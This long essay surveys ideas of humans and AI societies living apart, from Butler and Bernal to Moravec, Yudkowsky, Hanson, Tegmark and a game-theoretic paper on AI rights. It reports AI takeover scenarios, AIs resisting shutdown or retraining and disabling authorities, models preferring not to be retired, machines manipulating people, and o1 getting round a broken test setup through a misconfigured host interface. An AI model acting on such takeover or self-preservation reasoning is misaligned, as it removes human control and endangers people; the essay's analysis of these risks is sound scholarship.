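# Humans and machine societies living apart, and what it would mean for human agency

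## What living apart means and where the idea comes from

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), separation means that humans and advanced machines each run their own affairs, with little exchange between them. Writers who take the idea seriously suppose that machines may neither destroy humanity nor serve it for ever, and may come to pursue their own goals in places and economies that people hardly enter. The idea is older than the electronic computer, and most writing about it is speculation or fiction.

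The British writer Brian Aldiss imagined one such world in a short story, which Author Wars' bibliographic page *Neanderthal Planet* dates to 1960. In a future Manhattan, intelligent machines have become independent of people. They think and communicate very quickly and precisely, and they find human problems primitive and mostly dull. The 19,940 remaining humans live on a reserve, where the machines largely ignore them unless somebody wanders into machine territory. When an author named Anderson walks out in defiance, a robot tranquillises him and prepares to take him back.

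A machine society is many AI systems that deal mostly with one another and pursue goals that humans do not set case by case. The human domain is the territory, resources and institutions that humans still direct, which amount to very little in Aldiss's story. The boundary is the physical or legal line between the two, together with the rules for crossing it. Aldiss's machines enforce this boundary against people.

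### Four kinds of separation

Humans and machine societies can live apart in several ways. Separation is spatial when they occupy different places, economic when they trade little and neither depends on the other's goods or labour, and political when each makes its own rules and has no say in the other's. A lack of understanding can also separate them, when people can no longer follow what the machines are doing or why.

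Any of these kinds of separation can exist without the others. Suppose a company staffed entirely by AI systems occupies an industrial estate at the edge of a town. It buys the town's electricity, sells medicines in its shops and obeys its bylaws, but nobody in the town can follow the research behind the medicines. The company is separate from the town only in that people can't understand its work. Now suppose robots mine an asteroid on human orders, ship all the ore to Earth and send back reports that any engineer can check. They are millions of kilometres away but otherwise belong to the human economy. The town has the harder problem, because a council that cannot tell what its neighbours are doing will struggle to enforce its bylaws on them.

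### Three senses of human agency

Human agency, people's power to direct their own affairs, also needs to be divided into three kinds. Personal agency is power over one's own life, such as choosing where to live, whom to marry and what work to do. Collective agency is a community's power over its common affairs, including its laws and taxes. Long-run agency is humanity's power over the course of civilisation across centuries, for example over whether people settle other planets and what new kinds of mind come to exist.

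People can keep personal agency while losing long-run agency. In one such scenario, everyone in a human domain has a house, an income and a free choice of occupation, and elected councils run the schools. Outside it, machines decide how to use the rest of the solar system and which minds to build next. A person living there might never be refused anything in daily life, yet nothing the inhabitants decided, even collectively, would change where civilisation goes. They could have reached this point through a handover, a deliberate transfer of the direction of civilisation from humans to AI, or by drifting into it. Some philosophers would add that even the personal freedom is doubtful if the machines could interfere at will, because it then lacks what they call non-domination.

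### Early sources

The idea that humans might give up the future in exchange for comfort appears in the earliest writing on the subject. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of the idea of evolving machines, traces it to the decade after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper article in New Zealand, "Darwin among the Machines", suggesting that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off for it. Butler said the article was the first part he wrote of his novel about a hidden country whose people have abolished their machines.

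In Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reads the treatise that started the abolition of machines some five hundred years before his visit. Its author fears how much faster machines are changing than animals and plants, not any machine that already exists. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people, he replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He grants that machines would treat people kindly for as long as they needed human labour, and that most people would accept the arrangement for better food and cheaper clothing. But he objects out of self-respect, saying that if he believed another kind of being could supersede his race, he would take no further interest in life. He thinks the loss of long-run agency is reason enough to refuse, even though he has no complaint about how people would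 live from day to day.

The author reckons that humanity would die out in six weeks without any machines, so he asks only for the destruction of the last three hundred years of improvements. The country settles on 271 years, after a long argument over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil war reportedly halves the population, and the opponents of machinery win it with the help of newly invented weapons. Butler was writing satire, but the detail about the weapons points to a real difficulty in giving up machines while an opponent keeps them. No machine society survives in Erewhon, so the book describes a refusal to share the world with one, which is separation only in the loosest sense.

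In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal thought that humanity might divide over machines. He imagined that some people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and colonise space, and he gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. The division was his way to end the quarrel between those he called humanizers and mechanizers without either side winning. One section of the species would develop a balanced human life while the other groped beyond it.

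Bernal then explained why this gulf would last when earlier gulfs between classes had closed. He argued that past aristocracies differed from everyone else only on the surface and had stopped advancing, so the rest could imitate them and catch up. Scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would go on advancing, and once they had altered their bodies, a physical barrier would separate them from other people. The majority, given peace and plenty, might happily let these experts run things. If the majority ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act.

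Bernal saw two obstacles to scientists separating from the rest of humanity. Science needs technical labour and new talent from the whole population, because nobody can identify a genius at birth, and scientists feel loyal to other people. He expected both ties to weaken. Scientific corporations could become nearly independent states and run huge experiments without consulting the outside world, which would be less and less able to judge them. The scientists would still live on Earth at that stage and manage the supply of food and comfort, so separation in politics and understanding would come well before separation in space and economics.

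Bernal thought there might not be room for both types on one planet, in which case the stronger would reduce the numbers of the weaker until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. The mechanised minds could avoid this by moving into space. He pictured them linked across great distances and occupied more with discovery than production, which would suit them better to cold, empty space than to a warm atmosphere. They could leave Earth to the old mankind, which they would regard "with a curious reverence". Earth might become a human zoo, "so intelligently managed that its inhabitants are not aware" that they are being observed and experimented on. Bernal remarked that this ought to please both sides, since the scientists would get knowledge and the humanists would get the good life. But he had also written that psychology would give the rulers the means to maintain "a perfect docility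 under the appearance of perfect freedom". If so, the people in the zoo would also have lost much of their personal agency without knowing it.

Bernal's text differs from later accounts of it. Taylor and Dorin describe the group left behind as rejecting technology for a simpler life closer to nature, and they treat the separation as a human decision. In Bernal's final chapter, the old mankind lives off technology that other people run, and the balance tips toward separation "almost imperceptibly", through changes that might force scientists into positions they would never have chosen. The keepers of Bernal's zoo are altered humans. He did consider artificial life, but he expected people to use it as an aid and not to let it evolve freely outside experiments. Applying his picture to AI therefore requires the further assumption that minds with no human past would feel the same reverence.

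In John W. Campbell's *The Machine*, published in the magazine *Astounding* in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, the machine decides to leave. The blogger mporcius (2021), who read the story and its two sequels in scans of the magazine, gives a full account of the plot. The inhabitants of a distant planet build a machine to improve their lives. It does all their work, and over many generations they forget how to manage for themselves and begin to worship it. The machine concludes that it is harming them and leaves. It then comes to Earth, makes the same mistake, and in the early twenty-second century announces that it is leaving again. It explains that the human race will survive, though many individuals will die.

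The air cars and food dispensers stop at once. Most people sink into savagery and cannibalism. A minority of self-educated people, including a hobbyist who has built an old-fashioned aeroplane, flee to an abandoned northern city and build a working community from what they find there. Yet within a few generations their descendants drift south, where food grows wild, and begin to worship the memory of the machine. In the sequels aliens conquer and enslave them, and another three thousand years pass before humans secretly bred for initiative drive the aliens out. Campbell's machine sacrifices individual lives for long-run agency and, by mporcius's account, fails to restore it. Only people who had practised old skills before they needed them could use their independence. A story proves nothing about real societies, but this one illustrates a problem for any plan in which people live on machine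 support and expect to take over again later.

Aldiss's story also ends with the machines leaving, but for a different reason. Before returning Anderson to the reserve, they question him about a tale he has written, and he concedes that it may be about a society held back by something primitive. Within a week the machines have vanished. Anderson believes that humans had been holding the machines back, since the machines still spoke English, built themselves in human shape and took personal names. Once they shed these habits, they become something abstract that people cannot comprehend. Humans are now separated from the machines in both space and understanding, and had no say in either. They were also lucky, because machines that wanted to be free of human influence might have removed the humans instead.

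### What the scenarios assume

Later scenarios, in which people live apart from an actual society of machines, share three assumptions, each of which has critics. One is that machines will surpass people, usually by reaching superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely, or even possible. His warning is fair, because the tradition includes so many novels and magazine stories, but it does not show that machines are unlikely to surpass people.

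The scenarios also assume that machines will have lasting goals of their own. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich has described machines as simply our slaves, and Butler gave a similar objection to a second writer in *Erewhon*, who sees machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. If that writer is right, humanity has no second party to separate from, and the subject becomes inequality between people who have machines and people who don't.

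The remaining assumption is that humans survive the transition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others argue that, without a great deal of preparation, extinction is more likely. If they are right, people would have to create a human domain deliberately. Bernal raised a similar doubt when he remarked that one world may not have room for both types.

Among writers who accept all three assumptions, or accept them for the sake of argument, the main views are these:

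- Separation would come by itself, because machines would have better places to be than Earth.
- Law, property and trade could secure it, as in the zones that the physicist Max Tegmark has imagined.
- A benevolent AI could guarantee a human domain.
- People would lose their influence little by little, even if no machine ever attacked them.
- Separate machine societies are a mistake, and nobody should set out to create them.

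## Two views on whether machines would leave Earth to humans

Opponents of the view that separation would happen by itself argue that machines could move into space and still take what people need to live, beginning with sunlight. Nobody has built such machines, so both sides reason from economics, ecology and physics, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about the machines' goals.

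### Why machines might go elsewhere

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, described machines leaving Earth for ordinary business reasons. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. His economic argument appeared earlier, in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). It begins with robots taking over farming and manufacturing while people earn a living by selling services to one another. Because robots do not buy those services, money collects in the automated industries and does not return to the people selling them. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford.

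His solution was to tax the automated firms. Their owners would still receive dividends, but he doubted that a majority with votes and free time would put up with a small class of hereditary capitalists. Governments would pay out the tax revenue as a pension, lowering the retirement age in stages until it reached birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". His closest existing examples were Kuwait and its oil-rich neighbours, where foreign labour does much of the work and the state spreads the wealth among citizens.

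People would control the companies through votes and software. Only humans could vote, so they would set the taxes. They would also build laws into the companies' programs, including requirements that law-abiding companies suppress outlaws and that overgrown companies split. The companies would still have to win customers, and Moravec thought they would learn to model human psychology well enough to steer people with subtle cues, as adults steer toddlers. His pensioners would have collective agency through voting but lose some personal agency to the companies.

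The companies then move into space because voters put high taxes on large and dangerous facilities on Earth, while competition for jaded customers requires ever larger research projects. Space has room and constant sunlight, and its vacuum suits electronics better than living tissue. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would build itself up from local material, radio new product designs home and receive market reports. At this stage the machines live apart from people but remain part of the human economy, because the parent company still sells to humans and pays tax. Human ownership would already mean little. The Futurist (1999), reviewing *Robot*, described these firms as owned "only nominally by people".

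The full break comes when a parent company goes bankrupt. Its research division is left in space with no customers, no taxes and few situations in which its built-in laws apply, and those laws weaken as the division redesigns itself. Some humans would join these machines. Moravec proposed that anyone who wanted to grow beyond broad human limits should give up their vote, their pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a homestead in space. He called both the ex-companies and the ex-humans "Exes". In this account, a machine society grows out of business failures and emigration without anyone deciding to create it.

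Moravec expected machines to take over Earth eventually. When Platt suggested in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, that the system of laws looked unstable, Moravec agreed and said that everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws controlling them. He expected the unsupervised machines to use up the material and sunlight around them, surpass the machines on Earth, and finally want the planet too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt, though he thought the takeover would be quick and painless and that the machines might recreate people in simulations out of historical interest. He gave his projection at least a 50 percent chance.

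Moravec expected the separation to end because space near Earth would fill up. He argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that as machines spread, undeveloped frontier makes up a shrinking share of their territory, and success depends increasingly on making better use of the matter already within reach. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said that the machines around Earth would be surrounded by others further out and unable to expand. Earth would then lie in the most crowded part of the machine world and would contain a great deal of matter that nobody was using for computation.

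A more hopeful version holds that the separation would last. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares superintelligence to a black hole: capital, talent and computing power flow in, and little of recognisable value comes back to human markets. Human economic life is left behind as an island. The post gives four causes for the divergence:

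- Superintelligence would use resources that humans do not value highly.
- It would gain less and less from taking part in markets for human goods.
- Each economy would specialise, because each serves different objectives.
- People would put up barriers to protect their economic independence.

Once the two economies had separated, people might feel as if superintelligence had never happened. The machines would be in orbit, on asteroids or deep in the ocean. Humans would go back to farming, craft, care and art, and would still trade with one another because they would still need food and company. After a few generations they would think about the machines as rarely as people now think about the invention of writing, and their histories would cover the episode in a short chapter. This describes what people would notice, and Bernal's human zoo would also seem normal to those inside it. The post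 suggests that a superintelligence might watch humanity from a distance, occasionally curing a disease or averting a disaster so that desperate people would not interfere with it.

The argument depends mostly on the first cause, the use of resources that people do not want. The post gives some of these resources deliberately nonsensical names, such as "hyperwaffles", to suggest that future machine needs would be as obscure to us as blockchain mining would be to a medieval peasant. But blockchain mining runs on electricity, which households also want. An activity can be incomprehensible to us and still use ordinary energy and metal. One commenter made a similar objection, noting that people's more refined wants have always required huge amounts of farming and strip-mining.

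Another commenter pointed out that if resources flow to the superintelligence and never return, humans are being drained, not isolated. The author answered that materials useful to people are far more plentiful away from Earth, which holds only 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass-energy, and that people could give up contested materials, for example by building aircraft from wood composites instead of aluminium. In the author's view, humanity would only need to be slightly harder to take apart than everything else. The author also said the equilibrium would fail if a shortage came early, before the machines developed alternatives, if some resources existed only in the human domain, or if the machines' goals specifically required things humans value. Given these exceptions, the post describes a possible outcome but gives little reason to think it likely.

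*The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay that the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, draws on ecological theory about when competitors can coexist. It begins with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Under the general rule, which biologists call competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely. Bardi applies this rule to AI without assuming that AI systems want to survive. Developers copy the models that perform well and discard the rest, which he considers enough for selection to operate.

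On Earth, humans and machines would compete for land, which people use for crops and machines would use for solar panels, and humans could be "paneled out". Bardi suggests that humans could keep the land where solar power is poor, much as grass survives above the treeline. Trees shade out grass wherever they can grow, but at high altitude the cold hampers the movement of nutrients between their roots and leaves. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the planet's ice-free land is poor for solar power and decent for people, including wet tropical forests, where cloud cuts output by 40 to 60 percent, and regions above about 60 degrees of latitude. The stronger sunlight in space would draw the machines away from Earth altogether. A panel in orbit at Earth's distance from the Sun receives an uninterrupted 1,360 watts per square metre, about seven times the average of about 200 at the best sites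 on the ground. Bardi puts the advantage in practice at ten or fifteen times.

The analogy is imperfect because trees cannot grow above the treeline, whereas a solar panel in a cloudy valley still works but yields less. Bardi accepts that machines could cover such land, but argues that scarce minerals would lead them to put their panels in sunnier places. Scarcity explains why they would use the Sahara before Scotland, but not why they would stop there if another panel would still yield enough to justify the materials used. Gause's flask experiment is evidence for competitive exclusion, so Bardi's argument requires the machines' niche to differ from ours by more than a preference for sunnier land.

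The human domain Bardi describes would also be poor. Machines would mine whatever ores remained, and a smaller human population would live by farming and by recycling the ruins of the previous civilisation. People would never settle other planets, so they would have lost long-run agency even if they were left alone. Bardi says we cannot tell from ecology whether the two sides would ignore each other or stay in contact. In a closing section he labels highly speculative, he expects the machines to be merciful because he thinks superior beings must be.

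### Why distance might not protect Earth

Machines that left Earth would still use the Sun's energy. A ring of solar satellites close to the Sun would collect light that now falls on fields, and in Moravec's account the machines in space eventually use all the solar energy available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) on this point, in reply to people who want faster AI development and say Earth will be safe because the solar system is so large.

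He supposes that a superintelligence builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light, and asks what it would cost to leave a hole for Earth. The answer is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so Earth receives roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky took his figure of 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ from an AI model and checked its size by hand. He then applied it to the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he put at $170 billion, and got $77.18. Arnault would not notice losing that much, but he will not send it to a stranger just because he is rich.

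By this comparison, a superintelligence with no interest in humans would lose very little by leaving the hole, but it would have no reason to accept even that loss, because it would gain nothing it valued in return. Humans could sell it something in exchange only if nobody else could supply the same thing more cheaply, a condition that also matters for human wages and land. Random generosity would not help either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

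If machines did care about humans, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because people need so little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food would take more because farming is inefficient.

 

Machines might also give up much more by sparing Earth than the sunlight figure suggests. *On Eating the Sun* treats the Sun's mass as raw material for computers, since the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. To spare Earth, machines that wanted to take the Sun apart would have to leave it intact or light Earth some other way.

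Some superintelligences might want little and leave Earth its sunlight, even if an indifferent one would take it. Yudkowsky answers that it takes only one that wants a lot. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with modest wants might still create an ambitious successor, because that could take the least effort. He also thinks training is likely to produce a mixture of goals, at least one of which would always benefit from a little more energy.

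Yudkowsky's example of an AI that does not give up is o1, which was then OpenAI's newest model. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test equipment. It scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. The episode shows that o1 persisted within a task, but not that it wanted anything once the task was over, so the claim that AIs would go on to build a shell around the Sun rests on Yudkowsky's argument about competition. That argument is hard to refute, because separation would happen by itself only if every powerful AI stopped of its own accord or the moderate ones restrained the rest, as Moravec's police clauses require.

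A machine economy could also make Earth uninhabitable through its waste heat, without blocking any sunlight. Nearly all the energy an industry uses becomes heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 terawatts, too little for its direct heat to matter much. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so an industry releasing a tenth as much heat as the absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by about 6°C, and one releasing an equal amount would warm it by nearly 50°C, even without any feedback from the climate. Human energy use would reach the lower of these two levels after only a little more than nine doublings. Heat would eventually give machines a reason to move elsewhere, but computers can tolerate temperatures that crops cannot, so the machines might stay until Earth was too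 hot for people to grow food.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that any laboratory or country that built superintelligence would doom everyone. They object to trying to build it soon, not to machine minds in space as such. According to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review by a critic who favours building superintelligence, a footnote in the book says that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, should eventually fill the stars.

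### Whether slight concern would be enough

Yudkowsky concludes that superintelligences will not spare Earth's sunlight if they do not care about people. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of his essay, accepted this. The dispute is over whether they would care slightly, since they would give up so little by sparing the sunlight that slight concern might be enough.

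The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI might leave Earth to humans. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reports that he finds it plausible that AI will be somewhat kind to humans, as humans are to animals. People kill cows because they benefit from it, but they collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. A millionth of the Sun's light is about 2,200 times what Earth needs. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has taken a similar position.

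Christiano has also discussed AIs that would devote only a trillionth of their resources to weaker beings. Whether that is enough depends on how much the machines own. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 1/450 of the light that reaches Earth, so it would not cover the sunlight lost through the hole in the shell. It would, however, supply almost 500 times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use. Slight concern might therefore keep people alive somewhere without leaving them their planet, although machines that had spread to 450 similar stars could cover the lost sunlight with a trillionth of their total output.

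Soares accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubted that it would do it that way. An AI could satisfy "the preferences of weak agents" by storing scans of their brains or by changing what they prefer, and many such interpretations of that goal would not help the people concerned. Human kindness to animals has the same defect, because it has produced nature reserves and factory farms that the animals did not choose.

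People also disagree about where kindness comes from. A reader commenting on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* summarised Yudkowsky as believing that human kindness depended on so many accidents of history that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of sharing it, and machine-learning systems practically none. The reader found this unconvincing because it assumes from the start that kindness is very unusual. Present language models, unlike aliens, have also learned from human writing, and developers train them to be helpful. But kind behaviour while people are in charge is weak evidence of how a mind would behave once it could redesign itself and no longer needed them.

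One answer in the same discussion of "nice" AIs sensibly separates two cases. If an AI places no value on human welfare, only trade, threats or compromise could save people, and none would work with a superintelligence. If its values are wrong but not arbitrary, it may value human survival a little and leave the hole. The billionaire comparison doesn't show which kind of AI people would get. Rich people do fund causes that catch their attention, and the species that created the machines would be a more noticeable cause than a stranger asking for $77.

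### The danger of the transition

Even if a mature machine society would leave Earth alone, people would still have to survive the years in which it matured. The first superintelligent machines would start on Earth, with its power stations, mines and factories, and Earth's resources would be easier for them to reach than those of asteroids.

A commenter on *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* imagined a superintelligence that blocks out the Sun for one to ten years to gain computing power, then uses that power to discover that it never needed to destroy a biosphere. It might then leave Earth in peace forever, but a year without harvests would have starved most people. The post's author conceded that the transition "would be extremely dangerous" and that nothing guarantees safe passage through it. The author also agreed that humanity would do best not to build superintelligence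 at all, and to keep its AI tools below the level at which they could improve themselves. The author considers the theory useful only because somebody will almost certainly build a superintelligence by accident.

Sparing Earth also becomes a small sacrifice only once the machines have expanded far beyond it. Yudkowsky's 4.5 parts in ten billion is a share of the Sun's whole output, but an AI that has just escaped from a data centre has only Earth to expand into, and leaving half the land to people would mean giving up a large share of what it could use. An AI that cared enough about humans to leave them their sunlight in a thousand years might not care enough to leave them their farmland in its first ten. If it valued the distant future as much as the present, it could accept growing slowly around people, unless it also reckoned that every year of delay put more galaxies out of reach as the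 universe expands.

One reason for early machines to be careful is that they would need human labour, as Butler's treatise-writer had already noticed. People would still run the power grid and repair the factories, so a superintelligence that killed them too soon would lose its own supplies. This protection lasts until robots can do the work. In Moravec's model, that happens while the machines still obey built-in laws and pay taxes, and the unbound machines start from small colonies far away. His transition is safer because he assumes that people have already solved the problem of control. The LessWrong post does not assume this. It also warns that, after the separation, the first superintelligence might treat the human domain as a threat if humans built another one to serve their own economy. Avoiding that would take commitments from both sides, and it is unclear whether either could keep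 them.

### Evidence that would favour either view

How much industry machines need on Earth before they can do without it depends partly on engineering. Companies are discussing data centres in orbit, which Bardi sees as the start of the migration. Sunlight is plentiful there, but in a vacuum a data centre can only shed heat by radiating it. A surface at about 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need over two square kilometres of radiating surface. Radiation in space would also damage its circuits. Bardi considers both problems solvable.

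Factories on Earth make the chips and panels for orbital data centres, and rockets carry them up, so a boom in these data centres would at first increase demand for Earth's minerals and electricity. Moravec's seed colony would have to make its own chips and panels. The Moon's soil contains silicon and aluminium, and asteroids contain iron and nickel, but copper is rare throughout the solar system, and Bardi thinks it may be hard to match the way geological processes have concentrated many ores on Earth. The dangerous period on Earth might be short if a small automated plant could turn lunar or asteroid material into working chips. But if advanced chips still needed a continent-sized supply chain, machines would have to stay and compete on Earth for much longer.

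Success in space would show that machines can leave Earth, which Yudkowsky has never doubted. His argument is about what they would want, and there is less evidence on that. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* mentions existing models that may prefer not to be retired, or to keep a public voice through a blog. Such wants would take few resources to satisfy, and a society of machines with them would have little use for a shell around the Sun. But the article also warns that such AIs would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives might turn down power over people, but calls relying on this extremely dangerous.

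The expectation of separation would be better supported if AIs' modest wants stayed modest as models grew more capable, and if AIs passed those wants on when they helped to design their successors. Evidence that training on harder problems steadily produces AIs that seek more resources than their tasks require would instead support Yudkowsky. Researchers can look for both patterns in present systems, though only in ones that people can still switch off.

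## Separation by law, property and trade

Machines that cared nothing for people might still leave human property alone if they owned property themselves and relied on the same rules to keep it. On this view, humans and machines can live apart in peace once both have enforceable rights. This would not depend on the machines being kind, but it would require institutions that do not yet exist, because AI systems currently own nothing.

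### Hanson's emulated minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world of brain emulations, or ems. To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain and run a computer model with the same connections. They could then train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson expects ems to become cheap within perhaps a century and then take over most human jobs. They would live in a few very dense cities, because minds running much faster than ours would notice even short delays in communication. Their economy might double in size every few weeks or months.

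Copying would push wages down. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to roughly the cost of the em's computer hardware plus its share of the training costs, which all the copies would split. If hardware were cheap, that wage would be far less than a human needs to survive. Humans would therefore live on their investments, far from the em cities. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and a person whose $10,000 of shares kept pace would end the year with about $41 million. Someone who owned nothing at the start would have no wage to live on and would depend on charity or taxes.

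The ems would do nearly all the work, so they might be tempted to seize humans' property. Hanson hopes that humans would instead become "the retirees of this new world". Workers today could seize pensioners' savings, but they would have to use the same courts and banks that protect their own. Ems would have a similar reason to hold back if they depended on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely connected ones. Many ems might also have human friends and relatives.

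Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, wrote for Econlib (2016) that this argument is "much weaker than it looks". He also disputed Hanson's description of humans as marginalised. In a second Econlib post, he asked readers to imagine foragers and subsistence farmers owning 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Such owners would hardly be marginal, but their wealth would be the largest target for seizure in the economy, and they would do none of the work that kept it running.

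Caplan's remaining criticism matters more for AI. He argued in a third Econlib post that Hanson's whole analysis assumes ems are just as human as we are. An em remembers a childhood and may have a living sister, whereas an AI system trained on text has neither. Only Hanson's argument about shared institutions applies to such a system. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), calls the book too conservative to consider later eras in which stranger minds may dominate. Hanson thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two by the calendar, so his retirees would soon need protection from whatever came next.

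### Tegmark's zones

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark imagines a "libertarian utopia" that divides the Earth into three kinds of zone. Superintelligent AIs run the machine zones, which contain factories and computing centres but no biological life. Humans, robots, uploaded minds and people who have partly merged with machines share the mixed zones. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and any machine with human-level intelligence or above. Life there resembles life today, but with less poverty and disease, and the inhabitants understand little of what happens elsewhere.

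The AIs accept one rule, the protection of private property, and apply it to humans too. The human-only zones exist because groups of landowners agreed early on never to sell to non-humans. Landowners elsewhere can profit from their land because automated production makes goods cheap while land stays scarce. They could sell the machines a small plot for an income that would support their families forever.

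Tegmark himself doubts that this arrangement would last. The greediest AIs would have the means and the motive to take human land, and even under flawless property law they might trick people into signing it away. A ban on land sales offers some protection against trickery, as long as nobody persuades the residents to repeal it, but none against force. The family that trades its land for a permanent income is more exposed, because it then relies on a much stronger party to keep paying.

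Secure property would not make the machines' lives good either. A machine with no property might die, and nothing in the scenario stops a machine from copying itself until its descendants can barely afford to run.

### Why the default could be conflict

Hanson and Tegmark leave open exactly when machines would gain by respecting human rights. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to work this out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider AIs that can plan strategically and whose goals partly conflict with ours. These AIs are "moderately powerful", meaning they have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a fight.

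Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may switch it off or reprogram it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the company usually would, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI cannot use its time or earnings to pursue its own goals, because the company owns both. An AI that expects to lose its goals has a reason to resist, and to disable the police and governments that would support the company.

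In the model, humans and AIs each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack or ignore the other side. To attack is to try to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. To ignore is to pursue one's own goals and leave the other side alone. Salib and Goldstein give these illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
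| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. It gives the two sides a combined 2,000, compared with 6,000 if they ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

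The model depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. That order follows from the assumptions that the winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein compare these assumptions with classic models of conflict between great powers, and accept that different payoffs would produce a different game. The model shows what would follow from these incentives, but nobody has observed AIs that face them.

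### How contracts and property change the game

Humans and machines could not protect themselves from each other simply by signing a contract not to attack, because an attack might leave nobody to bring a case and no court to hear it.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably work either, because it only transfers value from humans to AIs. AIs would submit to human control only if the right were worth more to them than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. Humans would respect it only if they still had more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack yields humans 5,000, they can give up 1,500 and satisfy both conditions. If it yields only 3,999, no transfer satisfies both, although the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Even a transfer that worked would keep humans safe only while they went on exploiting the AIs. The AIs would also have reason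 to expect humans to withdraw the right once they had to give up a lot to honor it.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the basic private rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. An ordinary sale without contracts is also a prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer would like to keep both the goods and the money. A contract solves this by letting the seller sue. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides benefit and can trade again the next day.

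In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 deals bring each side slightly more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack, which would end the trade. This makes continued trade an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, so each side still needs reason to expect peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would make the offer believable.

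The figure of 1,667 assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future deals would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but this is too optimistic. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, then even endless trade has a limited value:

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

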